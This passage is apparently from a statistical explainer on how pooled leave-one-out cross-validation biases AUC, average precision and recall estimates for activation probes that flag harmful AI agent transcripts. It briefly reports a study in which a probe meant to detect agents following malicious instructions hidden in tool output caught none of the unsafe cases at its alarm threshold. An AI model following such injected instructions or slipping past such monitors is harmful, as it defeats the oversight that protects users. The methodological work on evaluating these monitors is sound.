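All four changes are in the expected direction, and none would change a reader's opinion of the model. Austin and colleagues combined the four tests into one P value of 0.015, which somewhat overstates the evidence because their method assumes independent tests and two of these use the same patients. Signal strength can't explain the ranking of the changes by size, since the weakest model changed least. The number of positives and the type of model also matter, and chance may too, because the changes are so small.

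The experiments and the formula give similar rough estimates for the team with five harmful transcripts. If its probe separates the classes very well, the pooled AUC will probably be too low by about 0.01 or less. If the probe is mediocre, the AUC could be too low by 0.05 to 0.12 with well-scaled scores, and by more with heavily shrunken ones. Nobody measured these errors on activation probes in the studies above, so applying them to the team's case is an inference.

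### Other reasons why two estimates differ

Several things besides the label mean can make a leave-one-out AUC differ from one computed by another procedure. If a team gets 0.70 from leave-one-out and 0.75 from the other procedure, the label mean may not explain the whole difference.

Pooling also introduces an error unrelated to class frequency. Models trained on slightly different data differ in ways unrelated to the held-out label. Parker and colleagues point out that this noise pulls a pooled AUC towards 0.5, whereas the shift in the label mean pulls it towards 0. They saw a small effect of this kind in a breast cancer dataset of 98 samples, where the pooled AUC was slightly lower than the average within-fold AUC even after they balanced the training sets.

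The probes being evaluated also train on less data than the probe the team deploys. Smith and colleagues note that ten-fold cross-validation trains each model on only 90% of the examples, which makes its coefficients less certain. In the leave-one-out case, the deployed probe will have trained on all five harmful transcripts and may rank new transcripts better than the probes that trained on only four. Balancing the label means doesn't correct for this.

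The AUC from ten-fold cross-validation also depends on the random split. Smith and colleagues ran ten-fold cross-validation 50 times on one small Down syndrome dataset, changing only the random division into folds, and the AUC ranged from 0.805 to 0.964. On a caesarean dataset it ranged from 0.594 to 0.773. Averaging each estimate over 20 random divisions narrowed the ranges to 0.869–0.901 and 0.669–0.707. A difference of 0.05 between leave-one-out and a single run of ten-fold cross-validation could therefore come entirely from the random split.

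## Which classifiers are affected, and can the wrong one be chosen?

Pooled leave-one-out can lower the AUC of two probes trained on the same transcripts by very different amounts, because the loss depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread of the scores. Regularisation, class weights, the number of features and the type of classifier all affect the gap and the spread. The differences matter most when a team uses the pooled AUC to choose between probes, because the worse probe can score higher if it loses less.

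### Heavy regularisation with a free intercept

Most logistic regression software applies the ridge penalty only to the weights, not to the intercept. Training therefore sets the intercept so that the average predicted probability over the training data equals the training label mean, however strong the penalty. A stronger penalty shrinks the part of the score that depends on the transcript but not the gap g.

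Suppose the penalty multiplies the ideal weight in the one-feature model by a factor s between 0 and 1. The scores within each class then have a standard deviation of s·d', and putting this value for σ into the earlier formula gives

pooled AUC = Φ(d'/√2 − g/(√2·s·d')).

The first term alone gives the true AUC. It doesn't contain s, because multiplying all of a probe's scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order. The second term is the loss, which doubles each time s halves. The table applies the formula to datasets of 1,000 examples.

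| Shrinkage factor s | True AUC 0.760, 5 positives | True AUC 0.921, 5 positives | True AUC 0.760, 50 positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 0.708 | 0.909 | 0.756 |
| 0.5 | 0.652 | 0.895 | 0.751 |
| 0.2 | 0.466 | 0.846 | 0.736 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.733 | 0.711 |
| 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.432 | 0.658 |

With five positives and s = 0.1, a moderately good probe with a true AUC of 0.76 has a pooled AUC of 0.19. A team might think it had swapped the labels and reverse the scores, which would lower the true AUC to 0.24. Parker and colleagues warn about this kind of mistake after seeing pooled AUCs far below 0.5 on shuffled data.

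These figures are calculations, but Austin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the ridge penalty on random data. Logistic regression had a mean leave-one-out AUC of 0.48 at the weakest penalty and 0 at strong penalties, for every class balance they tried. With rebalanced leave-one-out, the mean was 0.50 across a wide range of penalties.

A team can roughly check how much the bias affects its own probe by comparing the gap with the standard deviation of the harmless transcripts' held-out log-odds. The probes that score these transcripts have all trained on five harmful ones, so the label mean hardly varies among them. A gap of 0.22 will do little damage if the standard deviation is 5, but the pooled AUC is close to meaningless if it is 0.1.

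### Does the type of model matter?

Austin and colleagues also tested a random forest (an average over many decision trees) and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which scores an example by the labels of its five closest training examples. On random data with 20 features, both had a mean leave-one-out AUC of 0.48, compared with 0.23 for regularised logistic regression. All three were significantly below 0.5. Austin and colleagues attribute the difference to logistic regression's predictions, which stayed closest to the training label mean.

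The spread of the scores explains the results better than the type of model does. Logistic regression also reached an AUC of 0.48 once its penalty was weak enough, so the results don't justify treating forests and nearest neighbours as safe and logistic regression as unsafe. By the formula, an AUC of 0.23 on data without signal means that the scores spread by only about as much as the gap, which suggests strong shrinkage.

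The nearest-neighbour result fits this explanation. In balanced random data, the share of positives among five neighbours has a standard deviation of about 0.22, while leaving out one of 250 examples moves the label mean by only 0.004. Montoya Perez and colleagues used three distance-weighted neighbours and only 30 examples, so leaving one out moves the label mean by 0.034. In most of their simulations, leave-one-out had a clearly larger negative bias than leave-pair-out.

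Parker and colleagues compared more classifiers on one task, although with pooled ten-fold cross-validation instead of leave-one-out. They drew 50 samples with ten normally distributed features and a total separation of 1, and varied the class shares. The classifiers were:

- diagonal discriminant analysis, which models each feature as a bell curve in each class and adds a term for class frequency
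- the minimum-distance classifier, which assigns an example to the class with the nearer average and has no term for class frequency
- support vector machines, which look for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, in a linear version and a curved one (with a radial basis function, or RBF, kernel).

Without stratification, every classifier except the minimum-distance one had a significantly lower pooled AUC than with balanced folds. Many fell below 0.5 when the classes were unequal. With balanced folds, discriminant analysis and the minimum-distance classifier had equal AUCs and were the best two classifiers in the test. Without balancing, only discriminant analysis of these two lost AUC. They differ mainly in the term for class frequency, so that term is the likely cause.

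Support vector machines lost even more than discriminant analysis. They have no explicit term for class frequency, but their boundary still shifts when the class proportions change. Parker and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the machines' weaker performance on this task, which gives class frequency more relative influence.

The bias also depends on the form of the classifier's output. A support vector machine normally outputs a distance from the decision boundary, but software can convert this into a probability. On a breast cancer dataset with shuffled labels, using probabilities produced more bias than using distances. The conversion fits its own small model to the training labels, and that model's output reflects the proportion of each class.

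A ready-made harm classifier such as Llama Guard, used without further training, is not trained on the team's labels. Leaving a transcript out therefore doesn't change its scores, and its pooled AUC is an ordinary AUC. If the team refits a calibration step in every fold, such as a logistic regression that turns the classifier's score into a probability, the intercept of that step can introduce the bias. Fine-tuning the classifier on the labelled transcripts could also introduce it, but how much would depend on how closely the network's outputs follow the class shares in its training data. The experiments above included no fine-tuned language models.

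A language model can also classify transcripts without training, using labelled examples in its prompt. Suppose there are 20 examples, 5 of them harmful. Leaving one out leaves 4 harmful examples of 19 if the held-out transcript is harmful, and 5 of 19 if it is harmless. If the model tends to predict whichever label is more common in its prompt, it will score held-out harmful transcripts too low, as a shrunken logistic regression does. A team could measure this by scoring the same unrelated transcripts under both kinds of prompt. The average difference in log-odds would correspond to g.

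### Difference-of-means probes

A difference-of-means probe has the simplest possible weights. If m₁ is the average activation vector of the harmful training transcripts and m₀ that of the harmless ones, the score is

(m₁ − m₀) · x.

This score doesn't depend on the number of transcripts in each average. Holding out a harmful transcript makes m₁ noisier, because it averages four vectors instead of five, but doesn't systematically raise or lower the score. The probe should therefore be free of label-mean bias for the same reason as Parker and colleagues' minimum-distance classifier. This is an inference from a closely related method, since they didn't test activation probes.

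The probe's pooled AUC can still contain noise from differences between folds. If the activations share a large common component, small changes in m₁ move whole folds up or down, so subtracting the average activation first helps.

As the ridge penalty on logistic regression grows, the weights approach a small multiple of m₁ − m₀. A heavily regularised model therefore ranks new transcripts in almost the same order as the difference-of-means probe and has almost the same true AUC. But its free intercept follows the training label mean, so its pooled leave-one-out AUC can drop to nearly 0, while the difference-of-means probe's does not.

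The immunity has a limit that is easy to overlook. To turn the score into a yes-or-no decision, many implementations subtract its value at the midpoint between the two averages:

(m₁ − m₀) · (x − (m₁ + m₀)/2).

This is the minimum-distance classifier, which scores a transcript by whether it is closer to m₁ or m₀. An average of four noisy vectors tends to lie further from any new transcript than an average of five. Holding out a harmful transcript leaves only four in the harmful average, so the held-out transcript looks less harmful than it should.

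The effect is small with few features, and Parker and colleagues found no significant bias in their simulation with ten. It can be large with many features and few positives. If the activations had 1,000 independent directions of equal variance and carried no signal, the midpoint version would have an expected pooled AUC of about 0.14 with five positives, by a calculation that treats the harmless average as known exactly. The version without the midpoint would stay at about 0.5. Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, which would reduce the effect. The midpoint acts only as an intercept, so a team can leave it out without harming the ranking.

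### Thousands of features

The strongest evidence that activation probes might escape the bias comes from Montoya Perez and colleagues' simulations with 30 examples each. They varied the share of positives from 10% to 50% and repeated each setting 10,000 times. They used ridge regression, which fits a linear score to the labels by least squares, with the penalty fixed at 1. On data without signal, leave-one-out was clearly biased downwards with 10 features, but with 1,000 features the bias disappeared and leave-one-out performed like leave-pair-out. The bias was also strong when they applied ridge regression to sets of 30 voxels from prostate scans, with six features per voxel.

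Activation vectors are long, so the 1,000-feature result looks more relevant to probes than the other two. That result also makes sense, because a lightly penalised model with more features than examples has many chance patterns to fit, and overfitting spreads out the held-out scores, which hides part of the bias.

However, the software's treatment of the intercept may have contributed to the result. Montoya Perez and colleagues used the RLScore library. According to the documentation page RLScore's *LinearKernel*, the software adds a constant, 1 by default, to its measure of similarity between any two examples. This is equivalent to giving every example an extra feature with the same value, which is how the page for a related module, RLScore's *CGRLS*, describes the parameter. The weight on that feature acts as the intercept, and the ridge penalty applies to it as to any other weight.

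A rough calculation gives the size of the effect for 30 examples, half of them positive, with 1,000 independent features that carry no signal and labels coded as +1 and −1. The model can fit the labels by spreading small weights over the noise features, so a penalised intercept contributes little to the fit. The intercept differs by only about 0.002 between rounds that hold out a positive and rounds that hold out a negative, while the held-out scores have a standard deviation of about 0.17. The expected pooled AUC is 0.497, which agrees with the published result.

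With a free intercept, the difference would be 2/29, or 0.069, and the expected pooled AUC would be about 0.39. So the bias may have disappeared because of the penalised intercept as well as the number of features. Montoya Perez and colleagues didn't compare the two kinds of intercept, and this explanation is untested.

Parker and colleagues' breast cancer data also show that having many features doesn't by itself remove the bias. They trained a linear support vector machine on all 5,952 genes, with at most 98 samples. Pooled leave-one-out was still substantially biased unless they used the balanced version. With shuffled labels, the pooled leave-one-out estimate was again too low, although ten-fold cross-validation had only a small bias at 50 samples when the linear machine was scored by distance. Estimates for the RBF machine were much more biased on the same genes, because with the chosen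 settings the machine underfitted and behaved almost like a majority vote.

Several common ways of building a probe from few examples make it behave more like a low-dimensional one. A heavy penalty narrows the spread of the scores. Reducing the activations to a few principal components, or selecting a handful of neurons or features, removes many of the chance patterns that would have widened that spread. Austin and colleagues saw severe bias when they kept only two principal components of their repository datasets. These methods are sensible precautions against overfitting with five positives, so a team that takes them may be more exposed to the bias than one that doesn't.

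The bias is probably small for a lightly penalised probe on full activations, but it could be very large for a heavily penalised probe with a free intercept. The number of activation dimensions alone doesn't determine which case applies.

### Class weights

When harmful examples are rare, teams often give each one more weight in training so that the two classes count equally. Whether this also removes the label-mean bias depends on when they compute the weights.

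With weights c₁ for harmful examples and c₀ for harmless ones, the prior term in the log-odds becomes

ln [ c₁ · (harmful training examples) / (c₀ · (harmless training examples)) ].

If the team recomputes the weights in every fold so that both classes have the same total weight, the ratio is 1 and the prior term is 0, whichever transcript is held out. The weighted label mean stays at 50%, and the gap disappears.

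Now suppose the team computes the weights once, from all 1,000 transcripts. Each harmful transcript gets a weight of 100 and each harmless one about 0.5025, so that both classes total 500. Holding out a harmful transcript leaves a total weight of 400 for the harmful class and 500 for the harmless class, which gives a prior term of −0.223. Holding out a harmless one leaves 500 and 499.5, which gives +0.001. The gap is 0.224, the same as without weights. Fixed weights add the same constant, ln(c₁/c₀), to the prior term in every fold, so they can't remove the gap between folds.

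Fixed weights can create a new problem for accuracy. An unweighted majority vote is almost always right on the team's data, but the fixed weights put the two classes in an exact tie, so a weighted majority vote would misclassify all 1,000 transcripts. The same thing happens in the example of 50 positives and 50 negatives.

Parker and colleagues tested fixed weights with a linear support vector machine on 30 samples with five features and a weak signal. They set the weights and the decision threshold from the class proportions of the whole dataset. The bias in accuracy normally appears only when the classes are nearly equal in size, but here it appeared at every class proportion they tried.

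The "balanced" option in scikit-learn computes class weights from the training labels, so standard cross-validation code recomputes them in each fold, whereas weights set by hand stay fixed. Two teams that both report using class weights may therefore have very different amounts of bias.

Recomputing the weights doesn't guarantee an unbiased AUC either. It keeps the weighted label mean constant, which removes one cause of the bias, but another can remain when there are five positives and many features. Under a heavy penalty, logistic regression with balanced weights gives approximately the same scores, up to a constant factor, as the difference-of-means probe with its midpoint subtracted. It then has the same problem of comparing each held-out harmful transcript with the average of the other four.

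Weighting that overcorrects, so that scores rise when positives become scarcer, would inflate the AUC instead, as happens with the negative-mean predictor.

### Choosing a penalty or a model

The bias can affect which classifier a team chooses because candidates lose different amounts of AUC. The loss depends on the spread of a candidate's scores, which is one of the main differences between candidates.

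Suppose the team evaluates two probes on its 1,000 transcripts. One has a true AUC of 0.92 and a heavy penalty, with s = 0.1. The other has a true AUC of 0.80 and no shrinkage. By the formula, their expected pooled AUCs are 0.73 and 0.76, so the worse probe would probably score higher. Both figures look plausible, so the team would have no reason to suspect an error.

Parker and colleagues saw a reversal like this in their ten-feature simulation. With unstratified folds, a lightly regularised linear support vector machine appeared worse than the RBF one at all but the most extreme class shares. With balanced folds, it was clearly better. *Leave-one-out crossvalidation favors inaccurate estimators* likewise reports that the bias is larger for methods with small variance. The bias therefore counts against stable methods, although stability is usually a reason to prefer a method when data are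 scarce.

The choice of penalty is especially vulnerable to this bias. Geroldinger and colleagues generated six datasets of 50 observations with no signal and fitted 96 ridge models to each, with penalties ranging from very weak to very strong. On 100,000 new observations, the AUC stayed close to 0.5 at every strength. The leave-one-out AUC was higher with weaker penalties, so a researcher using it to choose the penalty would have seen a benefit that didn't exist.

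Austin and colleagues showed a similar effect on real data, using the T-cell measurements that predict side effects of cancer immunotherapy. They fitted logistic regression at 13 penalty strengths. The highest AUC under ordinary leave-one-out was 0.817, at strengths from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻², while the highest under rebalanced leave-one-out was 0.845, at strengths from 10² to 10⁵. Some of the strongly penalised models had an AUC of 0 under ordinary leave-one-out, although models in that range had some of the highest AUCs under the rebalanced version.

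The 0.028 difference between these two AUCs doesn't measure how much performance a researcher would lose by tuning the wrong way, because each AUC is the highest of 13 estimates and ordinary leave-one-out also underestimates the performance of the model it selects. Measuring that loss would require testing both selected models on new patients, and Austin and colleagues didn't report such a test.

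Nested cross-validation, the usual safeguard against errors from tuning, doesn't remove label-mean bias when its outer loop is ordinary leave-one-out. The inner loop chooses the penalty using only the training data of each fold, but the outer loop evaluates the result by pooling scores from models with different training label means. On random datasets of 50 examples, Austin and colleagues found that ordinary leave-one-out in the outer loop gave AUCs below 0.5, whether the inner loop used leave-one-out or five folds. With a rebalanced outer loop, the AUCs were consistent with 0.5.

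On the immunotherapy data, the two nested versions with an ordinary outer loop gave AUCs of 0.819 and 0.815, and the two with a rebalanced outer loop gave 0.835 and 0.838. Changing the inner loop made little difference. This suggests most of the improvement came from a fairer final evaluation and little from a better choice of penalty, at least for this dataset.

Choosing too weak a penalty could matter more or less for activation probes. In the one-feature model, the penalty changes only the scale of the scores, so a wrong choice wouldn't affect the ranking of new transcripts. With thousands of features, it also changes the direction of the weights. A strong penalty pulls them towards the difference of the class averages, while a weak one lets them fit chance patterns in five harmful transcripts. If the difference of averages is the better direction for a task, pooled leave-one-out would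 lead the team to choose a penalty that moves the weights away from it.

Tuning by a different measure can reduce the problem. A contributor to the forum for the statistical software Stan notes in the thread *Recent paper* that the bias is smaller for smooth measures such as the log score, which rates each predicted probability separately. Two models fitted to the same data are also likely to have similar biases in their log scores, so much of the error cancels when they are compared. The contributor expects the remaining error to be small relative to the uncertainty of the comparison, but bases this on experience, not extensive simulations.

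## What happens to precision-recall curves, alarm thresholds and other measures?

Label-mean bias also affects two measures that a team looking for rare harm may prefer to the AUC: average precision, and the share of harmful transcripts caught at a tolerable rate of false alarms. Both use the same ranking of transcripts as the AUC, and under leave-one-out that ranking mixes scores from probes with different training label means. When a harmful transcript's score is too low, harmless transcripts move above it, which lowers precision and can lower recall.

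### Average precision

Austin and colleagues use their dummy predictors to show the effect on the area under the precision-recall curve. The negative-mean predictor gets a perfect 1, and the training-mean predictor gets the worst possible value. They expect the bias to lower this area for ordinary models too, but they report only AUCs for the classifiers they trained, so the size of the loss for a working probe has to be calculated.

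In the earlier example, five harmful transcripts had 0, 3, 10, 50 and 200 harmless ones ranked above them, giving an AUC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.35. Suppose that a single probe would produce this ranking and that the harmless scores are normally distributed. Without shrinkage, the gap of 0.224 lowers each harmful transcript by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The last four then have about 4, 13, 61 and 229 harmless transcripts above them, and the AUC falls to 0.94. Average precision depends mostly on the top transcript. It is 0.32 if that transcript stays first and 0.22 if one harmless transcript moves above it. With a shrinkage factor of 0.1, the shift is about one standard deviation. The AUC falls to about 0.81, and average precision falls to about 0.04 if the top transcript originally scored only just above the highest harmless one.

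In the extreme case, every harmful transcript ranks below every harmless one. The AUC is then 0, which is so far below chance that it points to a fault in the evaluation. Average precision gives no such warning. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, derive its minimum. The highest-ranked positive has all N − k negatives above it, so the precision at its rank is 1/(N − k + 1). At the next positive it is 2/(N − k + 2), and so on. The average is

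minimum AP = (1/k) × Σ i / (N − k + i), for i from 1 to k.

For the team this is (1/996 + 2/997 + 3/998 + 4/999 + 5/1000)/5, or 0.0030.

For comparison, a random ranking puts a given harmful transcript at each rank i with equal probability. On average, a share (k − 1)/(N − 1) of the i − 1 places above it hold other harmful transcripts. Averaging the resulting precision over all ranks gives

expected AP = (k − 1)/(N − 1) + (N − k)/(N − 1) × H/N,

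where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. This is a special case of a formula by Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*. With N = 1,000, H is 7.49, and the expected value is 0.0040 + 0.0075 = 0.0115.

That is more than twice the share of positives, 0.005, which evaluators usually take as the random baseline. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, calls the share an excellent approximation for collections of at least 600 documents, because the difference was below 0.01 in every such case he tested. The difference is also below 0.01 here, but it is larger than the share itself because there are so few positives.

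When positives are rare, a report that rounds average precision to two decimals would show 0.00 for the worst possible ranking and 0.01 for a random one, and both look like an ordinary probe that doesn't work. Boyd and colleagues propose rescaling the area under the curve so that the worst ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1, but the same rescaling of average precision would put a random ranking at only 0.008. Average precision clearly separates the worst ranking from a random one only when positives are common. With 500 harmful transcripts out of 1,000, the worst ranking gets 0.31 and a random one gets about 0.50.

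Tied scores can hide the problem completely. The training-mean predictor produces only two scores, one for each class. Scikit-learn's average precision treats each group of tied scores as a single step, so it would return 0.005, the same as for a probe that gives every transcript the same score. The supplement to the preprint by Austin and colleagues gives an area of 0.25 for this predictor when half the examples are positive, which is below the theoretical minimum of 0.31. It matches the area under a straight line from zero precision at zero recall to 50% precision at full recall, but Boyd and colleagues point out that the correct path between two points on a precision-recall plot is curved. The same useless ranking can therefore have a value of 0.25, 0.31 or 0.50, depending on the software.

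### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

People who use a monitor can usually review only a few false alarms, so evaluators often fix the false-positive rate, for example at 1%, and report recall. Tyagi and Heimersheim note that this measure can matter more than AUC in high-stakes uses where monitoring is costly. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In their experiment with probes trained on one to ten spam emails and tested on text messages, adding many negatives to the training data raised the AUC by 0.012 but lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 0.031.

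Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a much larger disagreement. A probe on an AI agent's activations predicted whether the agent would carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Its AUC over individual runs was 0.92. Gao then used separate data to set a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of test cases, each covering ten attempts at a task. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and calls the evidence insufficient. The result shows that a good AUC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm, although leave-one-out played no part in the failure.

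With 995 harmless transcripts, a 1% limit allows nine false alarms, so the threshold is the tenth-highest harmless score. With five harmful transcripts, recall can only be a multiple of 20%.

Leave-one-out applies this one threshold to scores from 1,000 probes. Label-mean bias leaves the threshold nearly right for the deployed probe, because the threshold is set from the harmless transcripts' scores. The probes that produce those scores were trained on all five harmful transcripts, as the deployed probe will be. The bias noticeably lowers only the harmful transcripts' scores, so the estimated recall is too low while the false-positive rate is about right.

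The one-feature model gives the size of the loss. If z is the threshold's distance above the harmless mean in standard deviations (2.33 for a 1% false-positive rate), then

true recall = Φ(d' − z), and pooled recall = Φ(d' − g/σ − z).

The table applies this to the team's 5 harmful transcripts out of 1,000.

| Separation d' | True AUC | True recall | Pooled recall, no shrinkage | Pooled recall, shrinkage factor 0.1 |
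|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

For a very good probe, recall drops much more than AUC. At a separation of 3 without shrinkage, AUC drops by 0.002 and recall by 0.024. With only five transcripts to catch, that drop in recall averages 0.12 of a transcript, so the team would miss one more transcript in roughly one dataset out of eight and see no change in the others. With heavy shrinkage, the same probe would miss more than one additional transcript on average.

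Some evaluators fix recall instead. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which uses probes to detect errors when language models call tools, reports the false-positive rate at 90% recall. In later layers, this rate averaged about 34% for models with 70 billion parameters and 50% to 60% for models with about 8 billion. With five positives, 90% recall requires catching all five, so the lowest-ranked one determines the result. Label-mean bias then makes the threshold too low. At a separation of 2 without shrinkage, the expected false-positive rate at 90% recall is 24%, but the pooled estimate is 27%. A team that deployed the probe at the pooled threshold would get the 27% false-positive rate, but it would also catch 92% of harmful transcripts instead of 90%.

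A guarantee about false alarms needs enough harmless examples. Suppose a team uses the highest of m harmless scores as its threshold. The chance that all m scores fall within the lowest 95% of harmless scores is 0.95 to the power m, which first drops below 5% at m = 59. Gao therefore requires 59 independent harmless cases to certify a 5% false-positive rate with 95% confidence. By the same calculation, a 1% rate needs 299. The team has more than enough harmless transcripts, but the guarantee assumes that one fixed probe produced all the scores, so it doesn't strictly apply to a leave-one-out list.

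### Why pool counts but not scores?

Once a threshold is in place, the F-measure combines precision and recall into one number. With TP for harmful transcripts caught, FP for false alarms and FN for harmful transcripts missed,

F = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, found that researchers calculated both F-measure and AUC in incompatible ways, often without saying which method they used. Even within version 3.6.1 of the machine-learning program WEKA, one interface calculated AUC from the pooled scores and another averaged the AUCs of the folds.

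Their AUC example is a text classification task with 38 positives, 2.5% of the data. A support vector machine had AUCs of 96%, 91%, 94% and 87% in four stratified folds, an average of 92%, but pooling the scores gave an AUC of 80%. Label-mean bias can explain very little of this drop, because each training set contained 28 or 29 positives, so the log-odds of a positive label differed by less than 0.04 between training sets. The drop arose because the four models produced scores on different scales. Two had similar scales, and the scores of the other two were shifted a long way. Forman and Scholz conclude that a pooled AUC measures calibration between folds as well as ranking, which most researchers who report an AUC don't intend.

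For the F-measure they recommend the opposite. In a task with 15 positives among 1,504 examples, the classifier caught 14 and raised 19 false alarms. Adding up these counts over the folds gives an F-measure of 58%. Averaging the four folds' F-measures gives 69%, and averaging precision and recall before combining them gives 73%.

They then simulated ten-fold cross-validation a million times with classifiers whose true F-measure they had set in advance. Only the F-measure computed from pooled counts was almost unbiased. The F-measure isn't a simple average over examples, so a fold with few positives can distort the averaged F-measure. Precision is undefined in a fold where the classifier flags nothing. In another of their examples, such a fold gives an averaged F-measure of 67% if it counts as zero and 89% if the software skips it, compared with 77% from pooled counts. Averaging also gives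 the lower figure in an example by Baygin and colleagues with folds of 10 and 90 cases, where the averaged F-measure is 73.3% and the pooled one is 79.6%.

Pooling counts is safer than pooling scores because each model's scores have already been converted into decisions. A correctly flagged transcript adds one to the count, whatever scale the model's scores are on.

Label-mean bias can still affect pooled counts. Forman and Scholz's simulation drew hits and false alarms at fixed rates and trained no models, so the bias couldn't appear in it. In leave-one-out, the bias can push a harmful transcript's score below a fixed threshold. At a separation of 3 and a 1% false-positive rate, the F-measure computed from expected counts is 0.40 with the true recall and 0.39 with the pooled recall.

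Forman and Scholz also warn against pooling scores for average precision, which they would calculate in each fold and then average. Boyd and colleagues would ideally merge the folds into one list, because that best represents the overall share of positives, but they accept that most models are too poorly calibrated for this. Averaging across folds also changes the scale. With five stratified folds, the team would have one harmful transcript among 200 in each fold. A random ranking would then have an expected average precision of 0.029, compared with 0.0115 on the full list, so averaged and pooled figures aren't comparable.

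### Measures that score one example at a time

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each transcript's predicted probability and its label, so it doesn't compare one transcript's score with another's. In the simulations by Geroldinger and colleagues, leave-one-out estimates of the Brier score were close to unbiased, and in nine of the 12 scenarios they had the smallest average error of the methods compared. But leave-one-out underestimated the discrimination slope, which is the average predicted probability for events minus the average for non-events. Like the AUC, the discrimination slope compares predictions between the two classes.

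The training-mean predictor shows how differently the same shift affects the measures. The table compares its results on the team's data with what it would get on 1,000 new transcripts containing the same share of harmful ones. Ties are broken at random, and log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the predictor assigned to the correct label.

| Measure | Leave-one-out | New transcripts |
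|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average precision | 0.0030 | 0.0115 |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 0 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.004985 | 0.004975 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.0326 | 0.0315 |

Leaving out an example multiplies this predictor's error on it by N/(N − 1), so the Brier score rises by only 0.2%. Log loss rises by 3.5%, and nearly all of that increase comes from the five harmful transcripts. If the team had only one harmful transcript, the predictor would give it a probability of zero, and the log loss would be infinite.

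Austin and colleagues found a similarly small effect on R², which compares a regression model's squared error with that of always predicting the mean. On random data, R² should be 0, and the median was −0.016 with leave-one-out and −0.009 with their rebalanced version.

The forum thread *Recent paper* supports much the same conclusion from practice. The user who opened it had compared leave-one-out with rebalanced and stratified cross-validation on several datasets and also seen the small negative bias. The person who replied about log scores wrote that the problem has long been known and is larger for accuracy and AUC, where balancing may help.

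Accuracy is on that list even though it also scores each example separately. A small shift in a predicted probability changes the squared error only slightly, but it can reverse a yes-or-no decision if the probability is close to the threshold. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, the training-mean predictor, like the majority vote, gets every decision wrong at a threshold of 0.5, but its Brier score is 0.255 instead of 0.25.

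Accuracy doesn't fail in this way on the team's data, but a predictor that catches nothing scores 99.5%, so accuracy is no help in choosing a monitor. The Brier score has a similar weakness, because always predicting 0.5% scores 0.005, close to the perfect score of 0. The team would have to report how much its probe improves on that baseline. Even then, the team couldn't tell from the score how many harmful transcripts the probe would catch with nine false alarms.

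## Is the bias larger than the other errors of a small dataset?

When a dataset has five harmful transcripts, label-mean bias is usually smaller than the error due to which five the team happened to find. For a weak probe, the two are about the same size. Other errors raise the estimate and can be larger than either.

### Sampling noise

Suppose a second team collected 5 other harmful and 995 other harmless transcripts from the same agent. Its AUC would differ from the first team's by chance, even if its probe were equally good. For the size of this variation, Parker and colleagues point to the Hanley-McNeil formula. If A is the true AUC, the standard error is the square root of

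[A(1 − A) + (k − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − k − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (k(N − k)),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ approximates the chance that two random positives both score above one random negative. Q₂ approximates the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives.

For the team, almost all of the standard error comes from the Q₂ term. Each harmful transcript takes part in 995 of the 4,975 pairs, so a single low-scoring one can put hundreds of pairs in the wrong order. Even with a million harmless transcripts, the standard error at an AUC of 0.92 would be 0.08.

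The formula assumes that the scores follow exponential distributions. The last column of the table instead uses the normal distributions assumed in the earlier bias calculations, which give less noise for good probes.

| True AUC | Label-mean bias | Standard error, Hanley-McNeil | Standard error, normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.638 | 0.123 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0.760 | 0.052 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 0.921 | 0.012 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
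| 0.983 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

At an AUC of 0.92, a bias of 0.012 is small compared with the noise, so removing it would barely improve the estimate. At an AUC of 0.64, the bias raises the typical total error from 0.13 to 0.18. Heavy regularisation would increase the bias further without changing the noise much.

The bias is largest relative to the standard error when there are few positives, because the bias shrinks roughly as 1/k and the standard error as 1/√k, where k is the number of positives. With 50 positives among 1,000 transcripts and a true AUC of 0.64, the bias is 0.011 and the standard error is 0.043.

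*What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) predicted heat stress in coral from 13 samples and pooled the held-out scores from three folds. On shuffled labels the AUC centred near 0.40 instead of 0.50, so the bias was about 0.10. This is smaller than the sampling error, which is about 0.17 for 13 samples in two roughly equal classes. Control models in earlier versions of the paper scored below chance, which the current version attributes to this bias.

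*Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) uses a rule of thumb that the standard error of an AUC is at most about 1/(2√n), where n is the size of the rarer class. The rule gives 0.041 and 0.079 for the two thresholds the paper considers, 150 and 40 examples, and 0.22 for five examples. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) treats AUC differences below two Hanley-McNeil standard errors as unresolved. By that standard, the label-mean bias in every row of the table would be too small to detect in a single dataset with five positives.

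### When a small bias still counts

Averaging over many tasks reduces noise but not bias. Suppose a benchmark has 50 independent detection tasks, each with 5 positives among 1,000 transcripts and a true AUC of 0.92. The standard error of the average is 0.08/√50, or about 0.012, the same size as the bias. If the true AUC is 0.76 instead, the standard error is 0.018 and the bias is 0.052, almost three times as large. The average would then have a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value.

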